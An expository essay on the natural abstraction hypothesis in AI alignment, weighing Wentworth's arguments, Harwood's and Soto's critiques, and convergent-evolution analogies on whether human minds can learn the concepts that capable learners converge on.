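# What the natural abstraction hypothesis requires of a learner, and whether human minds qualify

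## The hypothesis and the learners it is about

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world supports a limited set of useful summaries, or concepts, and that many different learners end up using the same ones. A learner here is any system that forms a model of its surroundings from observations, such as a person, an animal or a neural network. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend), proposed the hypothesis in 2021, and much of the later writing on it is his own or a response to him. Philosophers have long argued over the closely related question of natural kinds, which is whether our categories follow real divisions in nature or only human convention.

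The hypothesis cannot cover every learner. A tarantula, for example, will never form the concept of Bulgaria, however much information about the country it is exposed to. Anyone applying the hypothesis therefore has to settle which learners it covers, and then whether a particular learner is one of them. Most people who discuss the hypothesis assume that humans qualify.

### What an abstraction is

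An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some predictions and drops the rest. *Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) illustrates this with a computer running a program. At the lowest level, the computer is a vast number of electrons moving through chips, too many for anyone to model individually. An engineer can instead track the voltages at various points on the chips and predict the machine's behaviour almost as well. The engineer can then ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as an idealised logical circuit. Each step drops nearly all the information but keeps what is needed for the useful predictions. Formally, an abstraction is a function F that takes the low-level state X of a system and returns a much smaller summary F(X). An abstraction sometimes "leaks", meaning that a detail it left out turns out to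 matter, but this is rare with a good abstraction.

Most choices of F are bad, because discarding information at random loses crucial pieces and keeps many useless ones. Which choices are good depends on what the learner needs to predict, but Chan and colleagues argue that different learners will still agree, because only a little of what happens in one place makes a predictable difference anywhere else. Their example is a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has no use for the movement of each of the cat's hairs, because noise swamps those tiny effects before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction have lasting effects, so the mouse needs to track them, as do most other creatures near a cat, whatever they want.

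### What Wentworth proposed, and why

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) divided the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away from it. The second, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners use approximately the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.

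Wentworth treated human-compatibility as an empirical matter. He proposed simulating a realistic system in detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether a person recognises the result as a familiar concept. The tools for this did not exist, and his project was largely an attempt to build them. His wording has since softened. The 2021 text equates the summaries "exactly" with the concepts people typically use. In a 2022 interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022), he called the match with human concepts "an obvious next guess" and expected it to hold for the most part, though in some cases people's concepts may miss the natural abstraction. He suggested that the sign of a miss would be a word that confuses speakers whenever they use it, because no two of them attach quite the same concept to it. He did not count the old habit of calling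 whales fish as a miss, because in his view a whale sits at the edge of the fish cluster as well as in the mammal cluster.

The motive for the hypothesis came from AI alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about quantum states. To make an AI system respect what people care about, a researcher must therefore find those things among the concepts the system uses. If people and AI systems share abstractions, the researcher can hope to look inside a neural network, recognise what it represents, and use the right concept to direct it.

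In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers the opposite case. On his reading, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, expects advanced AI systems to think in concepts alien to ours. If this is right, and human concepts have no faithful translation into the system's own, the system could not robustly follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words mean. Researchers who study its internals would find only loose correlations with anything familiar. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

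That argument concerns translation from human concepts into the machine's. A person who wants to understand something an AI system has discovered needs translation in the other direction, which works only if the human mind can grasp the system's concepts. A powerful system might represent every human concept faithfully and still use others that no human could grasp.

Part of the case for shared concepts comes from how infants learn words. An image of n bits can take 2ⁿ values, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules for sorting images into "apple" and "not apple". A learner that had to find the right rule by elimination would need on the order of 2ⁿ labelled examples, and Wentworth puts n at roughly a million. Babies need only one or two examples, so they must already have some sense of which things are likely to have names. Natural abstractions would explain where that sense comes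 from. The arithmetic is sound, and it implies that infants share a strong prior with the adults who teach them, but a quirk common to humans would explain that shared prior just as well. Chan and colleagues themselves count agreement between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, add evidence from neural networks, which appear to contain representations of concepts that people recognise. They also note that researchers can often graft or merge parts of separately trained networks. They conclude that convergence is largely the default in practice. They say the field has lacked the mathematics to guarantee convergence, and as a start they offer the natural latent, a kind of variable that two learners can be sure of translating.

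### Four claims inside "convergence"

"Many learners converge" can mean several things, and Chan and colleagues separate four.

Their weakest claim is that most learners use subsets of one set of abstractions. One learner may track a rotating gear's speed, another its mass, and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom inside it. The claim can be true even if the learners share few abstractions, as long as they all draw from the same small set and ignore everything else.

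A small amount of information can still be divided into concepts in endless ways. Write ω for the gear's speed of rotation and T for its temperature. One learner might track ω and T separately while another tracks only the mixture aω + bT, and varying a and b gives a continuous range of possible concepts. The second claim is that the set of concepts learners use is roughly discrete, so they settle on speed and temperature rather than the mixtures. Chan and colleagues allow some variation, since learners with different values or surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of a concept, but they expect it to be small enough that neighbouring concepts stay distinct.

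Even if the set of abstractions is discrete, two learners might not understand each other, because the parts of it they use might barely overlap. The hypothesis therefore includes a third claim, that general-purpose learners can in principle learn every abstraction in the set. If that is true, an advanced AI system's concepts would not be fundamentally alien to us, except for those too large or detailed for a brain to hold.

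The fourth claim is that humans and machine-learning models belong to this class of learners. It does not require that people use every natural abstraction, and there may be many that no person uses yet.

This last claim does not follow from the other three. All three could be true of a class of learners that excludes humans, or of one that includes humans but in which they can use only a few natural abstractions and cannot acquire the rest. Chan and colleagues list human membership separately because it is a separate assumption. The fourth claim is that people are among the learners that use natural abstractions. The third includes people, in a parenthesis, as an example of the general-purpose learners that can acquire all of them. The third claim therefore assumes much more about people, and evidence that they use concepts like "tree" does little to establish that stronger assumption.

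No one has proved membership in another way either. Wentworth has hoped for selection theorems, his term for results of the form "a system under this kind of selection pressure will develop that property". Such a theorem might show that any process resembling evolution produces minds that use natural abstractions. Chan and colleagues surveyed the mathematics in 2023 and found no selection theorem that implied any of the four claims.

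### Which learners are in the class

Chan and colleagues say the boundaries of the class are "not yet clear". They report that Wentworth provisionally describes it as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". A distributed system, in the ordinary sense, spreads its work over many parts, as a brain does over neurons. A selection pressure is local when it improves a system by small changes to what is already there. Evolution works this way, and so does gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their numerical settings a little at a time.

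The word "local" matters in that description because small steps can't reach some useful structures. A commenter on Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, roughly estimates the difference. Suppose a solution has 1,000 internal pieces and is worthless until every piece is in place. A local process can find it only by chance, and the expected time is exponential in 1,000. If the same solution comes in chunks of at most 50 pieces, and each chunk helps a little by itself, the time is exponential in 50. The commenter had not worked out the proof, but the sketch shows why an abstraction might be useful to everybody and still not appear in any brain or trained network.

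Human brains seem to fit the description comfortably, but that doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has shown that every learner that fits the description converges. When Filan asked in 2022 which agents the hypothesis covered, and how many of them counted as "a lot", Wentworth replied that his mathematics did not yet address the question. Three years later, in *The Plan*, he divided the remaining work into a side that starts from physical systems and one that starts from minds, and described the second as "much more wide open".

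This leaves the hypothesis open to the complaint that "most cognitive systems" is too vague to test. If a researcher finds two systems that fail to share an abstraction they should share, a defender can reply that the hypothesis concerns only most systems. Since nobody has said how to list or count those systems, no such finding can count against the hypothesis. Restricting the claim to animal brains and artificial neural networks would make it testable, but it would then have no bearing on the unfamiliar minds that made the hypothesis interesting.

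Adding too many conditions can make the hypothesis trivial. *Abstractions are not Natural* lists requirements that learners might have to share, including senses, surroundings, physical constraints and goals, and warns of a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis" on which learners converge if they are alike in every respect. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) openly accepts a narrower claim, based on an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both must swim fast through water, and learners likewise arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar data and pressures. On this view, learners with different architectures or training may form different abstractions.

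The vagueness is a serious fault in a claim about minds in general, but it matters less when the question is about one kind of learner. We can then ask what a learner must be like for the hypothesis to predict anything about it, and check whether that kind of learner fits.

### Three conditions, and three ways to meet them

The proposals in this literature come down to three scope conditions, things that must be true of a learner before the hypothesis has any bearing on it:

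- Observations. The learner must receive information that bears on the abstraction, since a system that sees through a black-and-white camera has no basis for the concept "blue".
- Computation and memory. The learner needs enough of both to work out the abstraction and hold it, but not so much that it can do without summaries and store every case separately.
- Inductive bias. The learner must prefer the right patterns among those that fit its observations equally well, since any finite body of data fits a great many.

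Whether a learner must also have particular goals is a matter of dispute between the rival accounts of naturalness.

"Meeting" these conditions could mean already using an abstraction, being able to find it unaided, or being able to learn it when someone presents it. Chan and colleagues' example of a person who has never seen snow illustrates the difference. This person lacks the concept, so if the hypothesis concerned only the abstractions a learner already uses, they would fail to qualify with respect to snow, although nothing is wrong with their mind. If they travel somewhere cold, they will pick out snow as a distinct kind of thing after a few encounters, whether or not anyone names it for them, which shows that they were able to find the abstraction unaided all along. If they instead stay at home and a visitor describes snow and shows them pictures, they may well get the concept that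 way too, which would show that they can learn it when someone presents it.

With snow, a person who can do one of these can generally do the other. In other cases, a person may be able to do only one. Honeybees tell each other where to find flowers by dancing, and researchers studied the dance for years before they worked out what it meant, though anyone can now pick up the idea from a short description.

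Chan and colleagues' third claim is that general learners "can in principle" learn every natural abstraction, which does not distinguish finding an abstraction from being taught it. The difference matters a good deal for the hopes people attach to the hypothesis. An AI system needs to have the concepts people already use if they are to direct it in human terms. But to follow what a more capable system has worked out, people need only be able to learn its concepts when shown, even if no human would have come up with them alone.

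## The view that naturalness lies in the world and general capability is enough

Wentworth thinks naturalness lies in the world. On his view, physics fixes a set of useful abstractions, and a learner's senses, goals and history affect only how many of them it uses. A learner that is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks will be able to use nearly all of them, however it is built. If he is right, humans qualify as long as they are general enough.

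### Why little information travels far

The case begins with the loss of detail over distance that lets the mouse ignore the cat's hairs. This loss is easier to calculate for frictionless billiard balls bouncing around a table. In his interview with Filan, Wentworth estimated that each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's angle. If an observer's error about position grows at the same rate, an initial error of one nanometre reaches about 7 centimetres after 26 collisions. That is more than the width of a ball, so the observer can no longer tell which balls will hit which. A measurement a thousand times finer would extend the prediction by only ten collisions.

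Measurement errors don't grow for a few quantities, such as the total energy of the balls, which stays constant. In *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, Wentworth argues that even a superintelligence measures with finite precision, so its predictions about a gas would match a human scientist's. Both would track the energy and treat the rest as random, using the Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for a system about which one knows little except its energy. The argument doesn't depend on how either mind works. It applies only to predictions far enough ahead, because for the first few dozen collisions a mind with finer instruments can follow balls that a human has lost.

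Wentworth also gives an argument that doesn't depend on physics. If a function is picked at random from all those that turn a million input bits into one output bit, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits still knows almost nothing about the output. The missing bits leave 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, almost exactly half of which give a 1, so the known bits carry only about 2⁻⁵⁰ bits of information about the output. Nearly all functions with many inputs behave this way. Wentworth suggests that natural concepts come from the rare functions whose output can still be predicted when a few inputs are missing.

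In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth extends the reasoning to any long chain of influences. Let M₀ be the state of a hot toaster and M₁, M₂ and so on be successive layers of air around it. Each layer carries information about the toaster only through the layer before, so the amount can fall from one layer to the next but never rise. It can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on each layer passes on almost perfectly what it received, and Wentworth shows that this requires neighbouring layers to share some quantity, so that fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability approaching 1. In a closed box of gas, successive moments take the place of layers, and the constant quantities are the energy, the volume and the number of molecules. He concludes that all the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one "global ontology", and that particular learners' concepts, so far as they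 rely on natural abstractions, are estimates of parts of it.

A commenter who worked through the proof found the mathematics close to tautological, since it amounts to saying that a learner can't keep losing information forever. That seems fair. The proof also puts no limit on how much information survives, which could be three numbers or three trillion. Wentworth told Filan only that most information "presumably" isn't conserved so well. His evidence that the surviving summaries are small is empirical. He points out in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that small summaries must be common for science to work the way it does. This is good evidence about the subjects where science has succeeded, but those are also the subjects where the summaries were small enough for scientists to find.

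### The conditions Wentworth accepts and rejects

Even if the world has a limited stock of summaries, learners may not use them. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners must be similar in certain ways to arrive at the same abstractions. Replying in the comments, Wentworth accepted only one of these requirements without qualification, that learners have similar environments. Learners shaped by different environments may end up with different abstractions, and he does not count that against the hypothesis.

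He requires that a learner's goals, pressures and environment reward fairly general-purpose capability, and that the learner achieve it. The tarantula that cannot grasp the concept of Bulgaria fails this requirement regardless of its goals. He does not require learners to have similar senses, goals, pressures or constraints, though he expects those with very different senses to converge only if they are highly capable, as people had to be before radio waves and infrared became useful concepts to them.

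On this view, a learner's goals have little effect on which abstractions it uses. The critic asked whether a learner that cares only about putting one particular atom in one particular place would still adopt the natural abstractions as a means to that end, and Wentworth agreed that it would. If the atom is in a gas, chaos prevents the learner from predicting with anything better than the few quantities everybody else uses. Wentworth gave Filan a related reason. A learner can influence distant things only through quantities that persist over the distance, so any two learners that try to control distant things must work through the same quantities. A commenter on the critic's post compared these quantities to a few levers that control most long-term conditions, which anyone with long-term goals will want to hold. This reasoning does not cover a system that cares only about the cubic centimetre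 around it, but people clearly do try to control distant things.

In his reply, Wentworth also answers the complaint that no failure to converge could count against the hypothesis. He says one of the "most canonical" things that would falsify it is a lack of convergence among generally capable learners that share an environment but differ in their pressures, constraints or goals.

In his account, less capable learners typically use some subset of the natural abstractions, and those with similar senses or goals use more similar subsets. Even for these learners, the hypothesis predicts that researchers will not find simple networks spread across the whole range of mixtures of a gear's speed and temperature.

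The critic also reports a milder proposal, from a conversation with Alex Altair, that a small change in a learner's goals changes its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in its abstractions requires exponentially different goals. This would allow degrees of convergence, but someone would first have to define the distance between two goals and between two sets of abstractions. The critic knew of no work that had done so.

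### The argument from cost

Wentworth still needs to explain why capable learners would use natural abstractions. The critic wondered whether he thought it nearly impossible to model the world without them. He replied that it is possible but takes far more resources, and he argues for this by going through the alternatives.

A learner could skip abstractions and reason at a lower level, for example by simulating everything down to the quantum level. It would get correct answers, but it might need exponentially large amounts of computation, exponentially many rounds of training, or both. It could instead use a summary that doesn't match the world, which takes little computation but leads to wrong predictions and worse actions. Wentworth holds that all reasoning that is both efficient and correct "routes through natural abstractions". Learners can still use different natural abstractions and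 be wrong about different things.

A commenter suggested a weaker reading, that some abstractions take less computation than others and learners drift towards those. Wentworth said this wasn't quite how he thought of it. The difference matters because a calculation that is hopeless for a brain can be trivial for a computer. If the argument were only about relative ease of computation, each kind of learner might settle on different concepts. Wentworth's argument only works if the gap in difficulty between using natural abstractions and doing without them is too wide for these differences between learners to matter.

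For many physical objects the gap is that wide. As he told Filan, about six numbers summarise the position of a water bottle that contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³). The argument shows why a limited learner needs summaries, but it assumes that there is only one good set. It compares natural abstractions only with full detail and with error, not with other summaries that might be just as good. For example, a learner that tracks the sum and difference of the gear's speed and temperature, in fixed units, stores two numbers and has exactly the same information as one that tracks the two separately. Wentworth replies to such examples that the local structure of physics favours some variables over others, but that is a separate argument.

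Wentworth gave Filan the extreme case of a system that behaves optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, so that everything in between looks like noise. Optimal behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that a system has recognisable abstractions inside. He expects the extra structure to come from how evolution and training work, because they favour solutions that keep working when the data or the system's internal settings change slightly. Filan mentioned a possibly related finding that neural networks can memorise images of random pixels with random labels, but take longer to do so than to learn real images. This suggests that networks learn real patterns more easily than arbitrary ones, but it doesn't show that they prefer one good set of summaries to another.

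If Wentworth is right about robustness, general capability is not quite enough, because a learner must also come from a process that favours robust solutions. Human brains probably meet this condition, because they have to keep working through illness, ageing and the loss of neurons.

### Why humans would count as general

Wentworth argues that humans are capable enough by considering learners that discover their goals late. If the players of a board game don't find out how to win until it is well under way, they do best in the meantime to gather resources and information and to build tools that would be useful under many different rules. A learner in this position gains from tracking many natural abstractions, since any of them may turn out to matter, and from being able to pick up new ones as it finds out more about its goal.

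Wentworth claims that humans have this sort of general intelligence. Nobody can track every object in the world, but he thinks people can pick up basically any natural abstraction when they need to. Even if an AI system came to care about some peculiar molecular pattern, he expects he could probably understand the pattern once he paid attention to it.

The board game is based on a theorem that Wentworth proved in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth thought this claimed much more than their proof showed. The proof shows only that the best simple regulator is equivalent to one that works out the system's state and then acts on it, though the actual regulator might not work that way internally.

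His version adds a delay. A learner receives data X about the state S of a system and stores some memory M of X. Later it receives further information Y, which determines which game it is playing, and then it acts. For example, X might be an evening weather chart and S whether it will rain tomorrow. Someone who will only have to decide whether to carry an umbrella need only remember that decision. Someone who may be offered a bet on rain, at odds they can't foresee, has to remember the probability of rain, because for any two different probabilities there are odds at which the bet is worth taking under one but not the other.

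Wentworth calls a set of games sufficiently rich if, like the bets, optimal play differs in at least one game whenever two observations give different probabilities for S. If the learner also plays optimally and stores as little as it can, then M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′). It has to store two observations differently if optimal play differs in any game, and it saves memory by storing them the same way if not. What it stores is therefore equivalent to the probabilities for S given what it observed.

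This supports the idea that unforeseen goals reward broad knowledge, but it falls well short of establishing the conclusion about people. People don't play optimally or store the bare minimum, and the proof doesn't cover learners that only come close. The theorem also doesn't specify how learners encode what they store, so two optimal learners could hold the same probabilities, each in a form the other couldn't read. Most importantly, the theorem concerns what a learner should remember about a system whose possible states are already specified, whereas Wentworth claims that people can acquire concepts they don't yet have.

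Weaker assumptions give a weaker result. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) starts from simple artificial agents that do their tasks without any apparent model. It proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as it senses more. This result is about how an observer can describe the agent, so two successful agents could both fit such a description without sharing concepts.

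Wentworth argues that late goals reward generality, but he largely asserts that humans have the required generality and can therefore learn nearly every natural abstraction. His phrase "pick up" also leaves open how much time and help a person may have. Researchers took years to understand honeybee dances, for example. If people may take generations, the claim is easier to defend, but it is of little use to someone who has to understand an AI system's concept this week. If other people or machines may explain the concept, Wentworth needs only the weaker claim that people can learn it when shown.

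### Whether "sufficiently capable" assumes the conclusion

Wentworth told the critic that full generality "requires being able to use ~all those natural abstractions". If this is a definition, the argument is circular. Any learner that failed to converge would by definition not be capable enough, so his falsifier could never apply. People's generality also couldn't be used to argue that they can acquire natural abstractions, because calling them general would already assume that they can.

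The remark is better taken as a prediction, which requires measuring capability without mentioning abstractions. The theorem about late goals provides a way to do this. It defines a rich set of games using only probabilities and best moves, so a researcher could call a learner capable if it does well across such a set, and then check separately which concepts it uses. In practice, the researcher might choose a wide range of tasks in one environment, set a pass mark and limits on data and computation, train systems with different goals until they pass, and only then look for shared abstractions. The researcher would have to set the pass mark in advance, because raising it each time two systems failed to converge would make the test circular again.

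Wentworth can therefore avoid the circularity, but he then has more to prove. The critic ends the post by asking for a theorem that an agent that succeeds in its goals must be using a certain set of abstractions. With such a theorem, people could rely on capable learners converging instead of just expecting it, and the theorem might also indicate how capable a learner has to be.

Without a stated threshold of capability, nobody knows whether humans meet it. Wentworth told Filan that he thinks of the ideal agent as a limit which real ones approach, with humans nearer to it than *E. coli* bacteria, and bacteria much nearer than rocks. That ordering is easy to accept, but it doesn't specify how near a learner must come to the limit before it can use almost every natural abstraction. AI systems far more capable than people might all converge on one set of concepts, only some of which people can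 use. The systems would then agree with one another and still seem alien to us "in the places which matter", where *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* says Yudkowsky expects the mismatch. Wentworth could therefore be right that naturalness lies in the world even if humans are among the weaker learners that use only some of the natural abstractions.

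## The view that naturalness is relative to the learner

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that when two learners share an abstraction, it is almost entirely because the learners are alike, and that the world contributes very little. Others, more moderately, accept that quite different learners converge, but attribute this to pressures the learners happen to share, so learners without those pressures may not agree. On either view, whether humans qualify depends on which other learners they are compared with.

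### Changing one condition at a time

Harwood first asks what would refute the hypothesis. He imagines two learners that fail to share an abstraction, and finds that a defender of the hypothesis can always blame the failure on some difference between them.

The difference may lie in their senses, as with his colour and black-and-white cameras. Harwood suspects that for any abstraction a learner forms by observing a world, one could build a second learner whose senses would prevent it from forming that abstraction in the same world. Someone with only a sense of smell would presumably form different concepts from someone who could see but not smell.

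The concepts a learner forms also depend on its surroundings. A Sentinelese islander, whose people live almost without outside contact, has no concept of a laptop computer, and nobody would count that as evidence against the hypothesis. Harwood thinks it would count only if the man moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop ten hours a day and still lacked the concept. The learner's resources matter too, since the tarantula's brain is too limited to learn Bulgarian history from any number of lectures.

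Harwood and Wentworth's real disagreement is about the remaining factor, the learner's goals. It is useful for mice to recognise the vibrations of a cat approaching from behind, and for honeybees to recognise the dance that means there are flowers about 40 metres away. People don't ordinarily learn either concept, because neither helps them get what they want. A defender of the hypothesis might answer that people can still learn the bees' concept, so a completely different kind of learner has converged with the bee. Harwood replies that this happens only when a person sets out to understand bees. If the hypothesis is that two learners converge when one of them tries to understand the other, he would like people to stop saying that learners "naturally converge".

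He is right about the wording. But the bee dance is good evidence that people can acquire a concept from a very different creature, by long study or from a teacher, and they would need to do this to follow an AI system's discoveries. It may be an easy case, though. One commenter points out that people already had the concepts of dancing, communication, location and food, and only had to combine them. The same commenter doubts that bees have the concept, since evolution could have given them the behaviour without any abstraction in the bee. Another suggests that the natural abstraction here is distance, and that the 40-metre mark may matter only to bees. People who measured length in cubits, yards or stadia would all agree that trees are taller than grass.

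### The pixel game

Bees differ from people in senses and brainpower as well as in goals, so Harwood invented a game in which he could change one of these and keep the others fixed. The board is a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. The player sees all 36 pixels and knows where its cursor is. At each step it can move the cursor one square or flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps it scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and a point for every white pixel in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random pattern with the cursor in the top left corner. A path that visits every pixel once takes 35 moves, and there are at most 36 pixels to flip, so 71 steps are enough for a perfect score of 36.

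One program that plays perfectly has a separate rule for each cursor position and pixel color, which makes 72 rules. For example, if the cursor is at (1,1) and the pixel is white, it flips the pixel and moves on; if the pixel is black, it just moves on. A second program needs only four rules: in the top half, flip white pixels and leave black ones; in the bottom half, flip black pixels and leave white ones. This program uses an abstraction, a function F that maps each of the 36 cursor positions to "top" or "bottom" and drops the exact coordinates.

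Both programs score 36. Harwood expects that a system trained with a heavy penalty on long programs would end up with something like the four rules, and a system trained without it would end up with something like the 72. The two systems would have the same world, senses and goal, but only one would have the concept of a top half.

He then keeps the penalty for both players and changes the goal. Player A scores as before, but Player B scores a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Harwood expects A to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and B to develop "outer rim" and "middle square", with neither player's concepts being useful to the other.

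These two sets of concepts are unrelated. Of the 18 pixels in the top half, 10 are on the rim and 8 are in the middle, and the bottom half divides the same way, so knowing that a pixel is in the top half gives no information about whether it is on the rim. A board that is perfect for A scores 18 under B's rule, the average for a random board.

Harwood did not train any systems, but his predictions are plausible, and if they hold, goals alone can determine which abstractions a learner forms. But the board lacks everything Wentworth's argument relies on. Each pixel starts out random and changes only when a player flips it, so events in one place have no effects elsewhere. The game also doesn't reward generality. Suppose it did, and a player learned the scoring rule only late in the game. A player who had to be ready for all 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) ways of assigning a desired colour to every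 pixel could not group any two pixels together. Wentworth's view therefore predicts that this board has no natural abstractions for regions, so it is unsurprising if A and B share none.

A commenter makes a related point about what counts as nature. If nature is only the board, it doesn't include halves and rims, which exist only in the scoring rules. The commenter then puts both players on the same board, which makes B part of A's environment. A now has to learn B's concepts, the rim and the middle, to predict what B will do, even though A doesn't share B's goal. For instance, if A knows that both players want the same colour on 18 of the pixels, it can leave those to B and use its moves on the other 18.

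The commenter correctly calls this a clean counterexample to the claim that learners need similar goals, provided the learners are good enough at learning. Any system that has to predict people benefits from learning the concepts people act on, such as money and promises, whether or not those concepts matter elsewhere. People likewise benefit from learning the concepts of any AI system they have to predict, but they may not be able to.

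### The charge of triviality

Harwood imagines a defender of the hypothesis who ends up accepting that learners converge only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. Harwood thinks it is a stretch to call such learners a "wide variety of cognitive systems". If the defender keeps adding a condition for each counterexample, the result is the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, which is true but uninformative because it covers only identical learners.

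The charge doesn't apply to Wentworth, because he rejects most of the conditions, but it seems to apply to some defenders. Harwood reports that when he says many systems fail to converge, people tend to agree at once and then turn to another part of the hypothesis. One of them told him that the important work is proving things about environments, and that the hypothesis holds under a restricted set of assumptions, though how restricted is an open question. Harwood suggested that everyone stop using the hypothesis's name for a while and discuss what they think is true.

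A defender could also say that the hypothesis claims only that some natural abstractions exist, and that Harwood's examples were never among them. Harwood would then ask which abstractions survive a change in the learner's senses, pressures or goals. He says that if he felt combative, he would ask for any abstraction and build a learner that lacks it. Commenters suggested the counting numbers, "underwater", "full" and "empty", and the concepts of food and an agent.

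Harwood could probably find, for every abstraction, some learner that lacks it, but that wouldn't refute the hypothesis, which is that some abstractions are common to a great many learners. Both can be true, just as some foods are popular nearly everywhere even though every food has somebody who hates it. To contradict the hypothesis, Harwood would have to show that the exceptions are common, and nobody has a way of counting learners.

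Harwood also suggests that a defender could claim only that the universe has an objective set of abstractions, without claiming that most learners will find them. General relativity may be the correct way to think about gravity, but a learner might not care about gravity, might live before anyone has worked out the mathematics, or might have a brain that struggles with it. At least one of these is true of nearly every human who has ever lived. A handful of people found the theory and many more were taught it, so even if it is a natural abstraction, most people qualify as learners of it only through teaching, if at all.

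### A gas seen through different sensors

The pixel board has no physics, so a defender of the hypothesis can dismiss it. In a written exchange with Wentworth, Martín Soto argued that naturalness is relative to the learner using the example of a gas, the standard example of a system whose summaries seem to be features of the world rather than of the learner.

The exact state of a gas, or microstate, is the position and velocity of every particle. A concept like pressure groups together the microstates that have the same pressure, while the position of one particular particle groups them differently. Soto pointed out that, leaving small effects aside, the two groupings are independent, since knowing the pressure gives no information about where the particle is. A learner that cares only about the particle therefore gains nothing by tracking pressure.

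Wentworth replied that a learner can't choose how it sorts microstates. The limited precision of its observations determines which microstates it can tell apart, and it can only choose to discard more information. Beyond the very near future, chaos again leaves only pressure, volume and temperature, which summarise what the learner can know about the later state of the gas, including the particle's position.

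Soto and Wentworth are both right, because they mean different things by "useful summary". Let O be the learner's observations and Z what it wants to predict. A summary F is complete for Z if P(Z | O) = P(Z | F(O)), meaning the summary predicts Z as well as the full observations do. If pressure, volume and temperature are complete for the gas's whole later state, they are complete for every part of it, as Wentworth says. But he also notes that if the observations carry no information about Z, an empty summary is complete too, and it takes no memory. A learner interested only in the tenth binary digit of a particle's position can't do better than guess, so it has no reason to track anything. Physics therefore limits what any learner can usefully know about the gas, and the learner's goals determine how much of that it keeps.

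Soto then used Wentworth's reply to support his own view. A learner's sensors allow it to make a certain set of distinctions, S. Pressure, volume and temperature count as natural because they summarize nearly everything in S that helps with prediction. A learner with different sensors has a different S, and possibly a different best summary, so natural abstractions depend on the observer. They may also depend on goals, if we define them as summaries for predicting one particular thing. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

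How much he conceded depends on what happens when learners have different sensors. If a box has helium on one side of a partition and neon on the other, at the same pressure and temperature, removing the partition lets the gases mix without changing either. A learner that can't tell helium from neon notices no change and keeps using its three quantities, while one that can needs a fourth to track how far the gases have mixed. The second learner's summary includes the first's, so they can still communicate about everything the first learner knows. Here the sensors only affect how many of the natural abstractions a learner uses, which Wentworth's view allows. Soto's point would be a more serious problem for that view if different sensors led to summaries that couldn't be translated into each other, but he gave no example of this.

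Soto also explains why the dependence might fade. A learner can use the distinctions in S to build instruments, such as a thermal camera, and to form correct hypotheses about things it can't observe directly, which gives it a larger set, S′. It has a reason to keep extending the set, because a distinction that never mattered before may come to matter, as when someone's survival depends on the position of an electron. Two learners that keep doing this should end up with nearly the same set, although Soto allows that some trace of their starting points may remain. He guesses that observer-dependence won't be a problem for Wentworth's practical plans, but he would like quantitative arguments for this.

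The concession changes what a defender has to show about humans. If the natural summary of a gas depended only on the gas, any competent observer of gases would qualify. If it also depends on S, people qualify because they can use instruments and theories to extend their S until it resembles that of other capable learners.

### Convergence that depends on shared pressures

The moderate version grew out of an analogy with biology in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023). *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post probably by Jan Kulveit, applies the analogy to concepts and reuses the earlier passage on sharks and dolphins almost word for word.

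Kulveit and rosehadshar describe convergent evolution in terms of an attractor, a pressure and a basin. The attractor is the form that separate lineages arrive at, such as the body shape that sharks and dolphins share. The pressure comes from the laws of hydrodynamics and the need to swim fast without wasting energy. The basin is the range of starting points from which the pressure leads to the attractor. Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone, so they are outside the basin and have quite different shapes. Convergence therefore always depends on conditions that could have been different. Kulveit and rosehadshar read the natural abstraction hypothesis as a claim that certain concepts are attractors. They warn that advanced AI systems may be outside the basin for some properties that people in AI alignment assume to be convergent.

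Biologists have a similar dispute. Stephen Jay Gould argued that replaying the "tape of life" would produce radically different evolutionary outcomes. In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, Powell and Mariscal (2015) note that many scholars take convergent evolution as evidence against this claim, and they examine how strong that evidence is.

Convergence counts as evidence only if the origins are separate. Many animals have hooves, but they inherited them from a common ancestor, so Kulveit and rosehadshar take the spread of hooves to show only that hooves do no harm. People share ancestors and the basic plan of their brains, so their agreement about what a tree is is more like the spread of hooves than like the similar shape of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately. A language model that learns from human writing has also inherited a good deal from people. *Convergent Abstraction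 Hypothesis* gives a better example, neural networks that learn a concept of apples from raw photographs. Their origin is more separate, although people still chose what to photograph.

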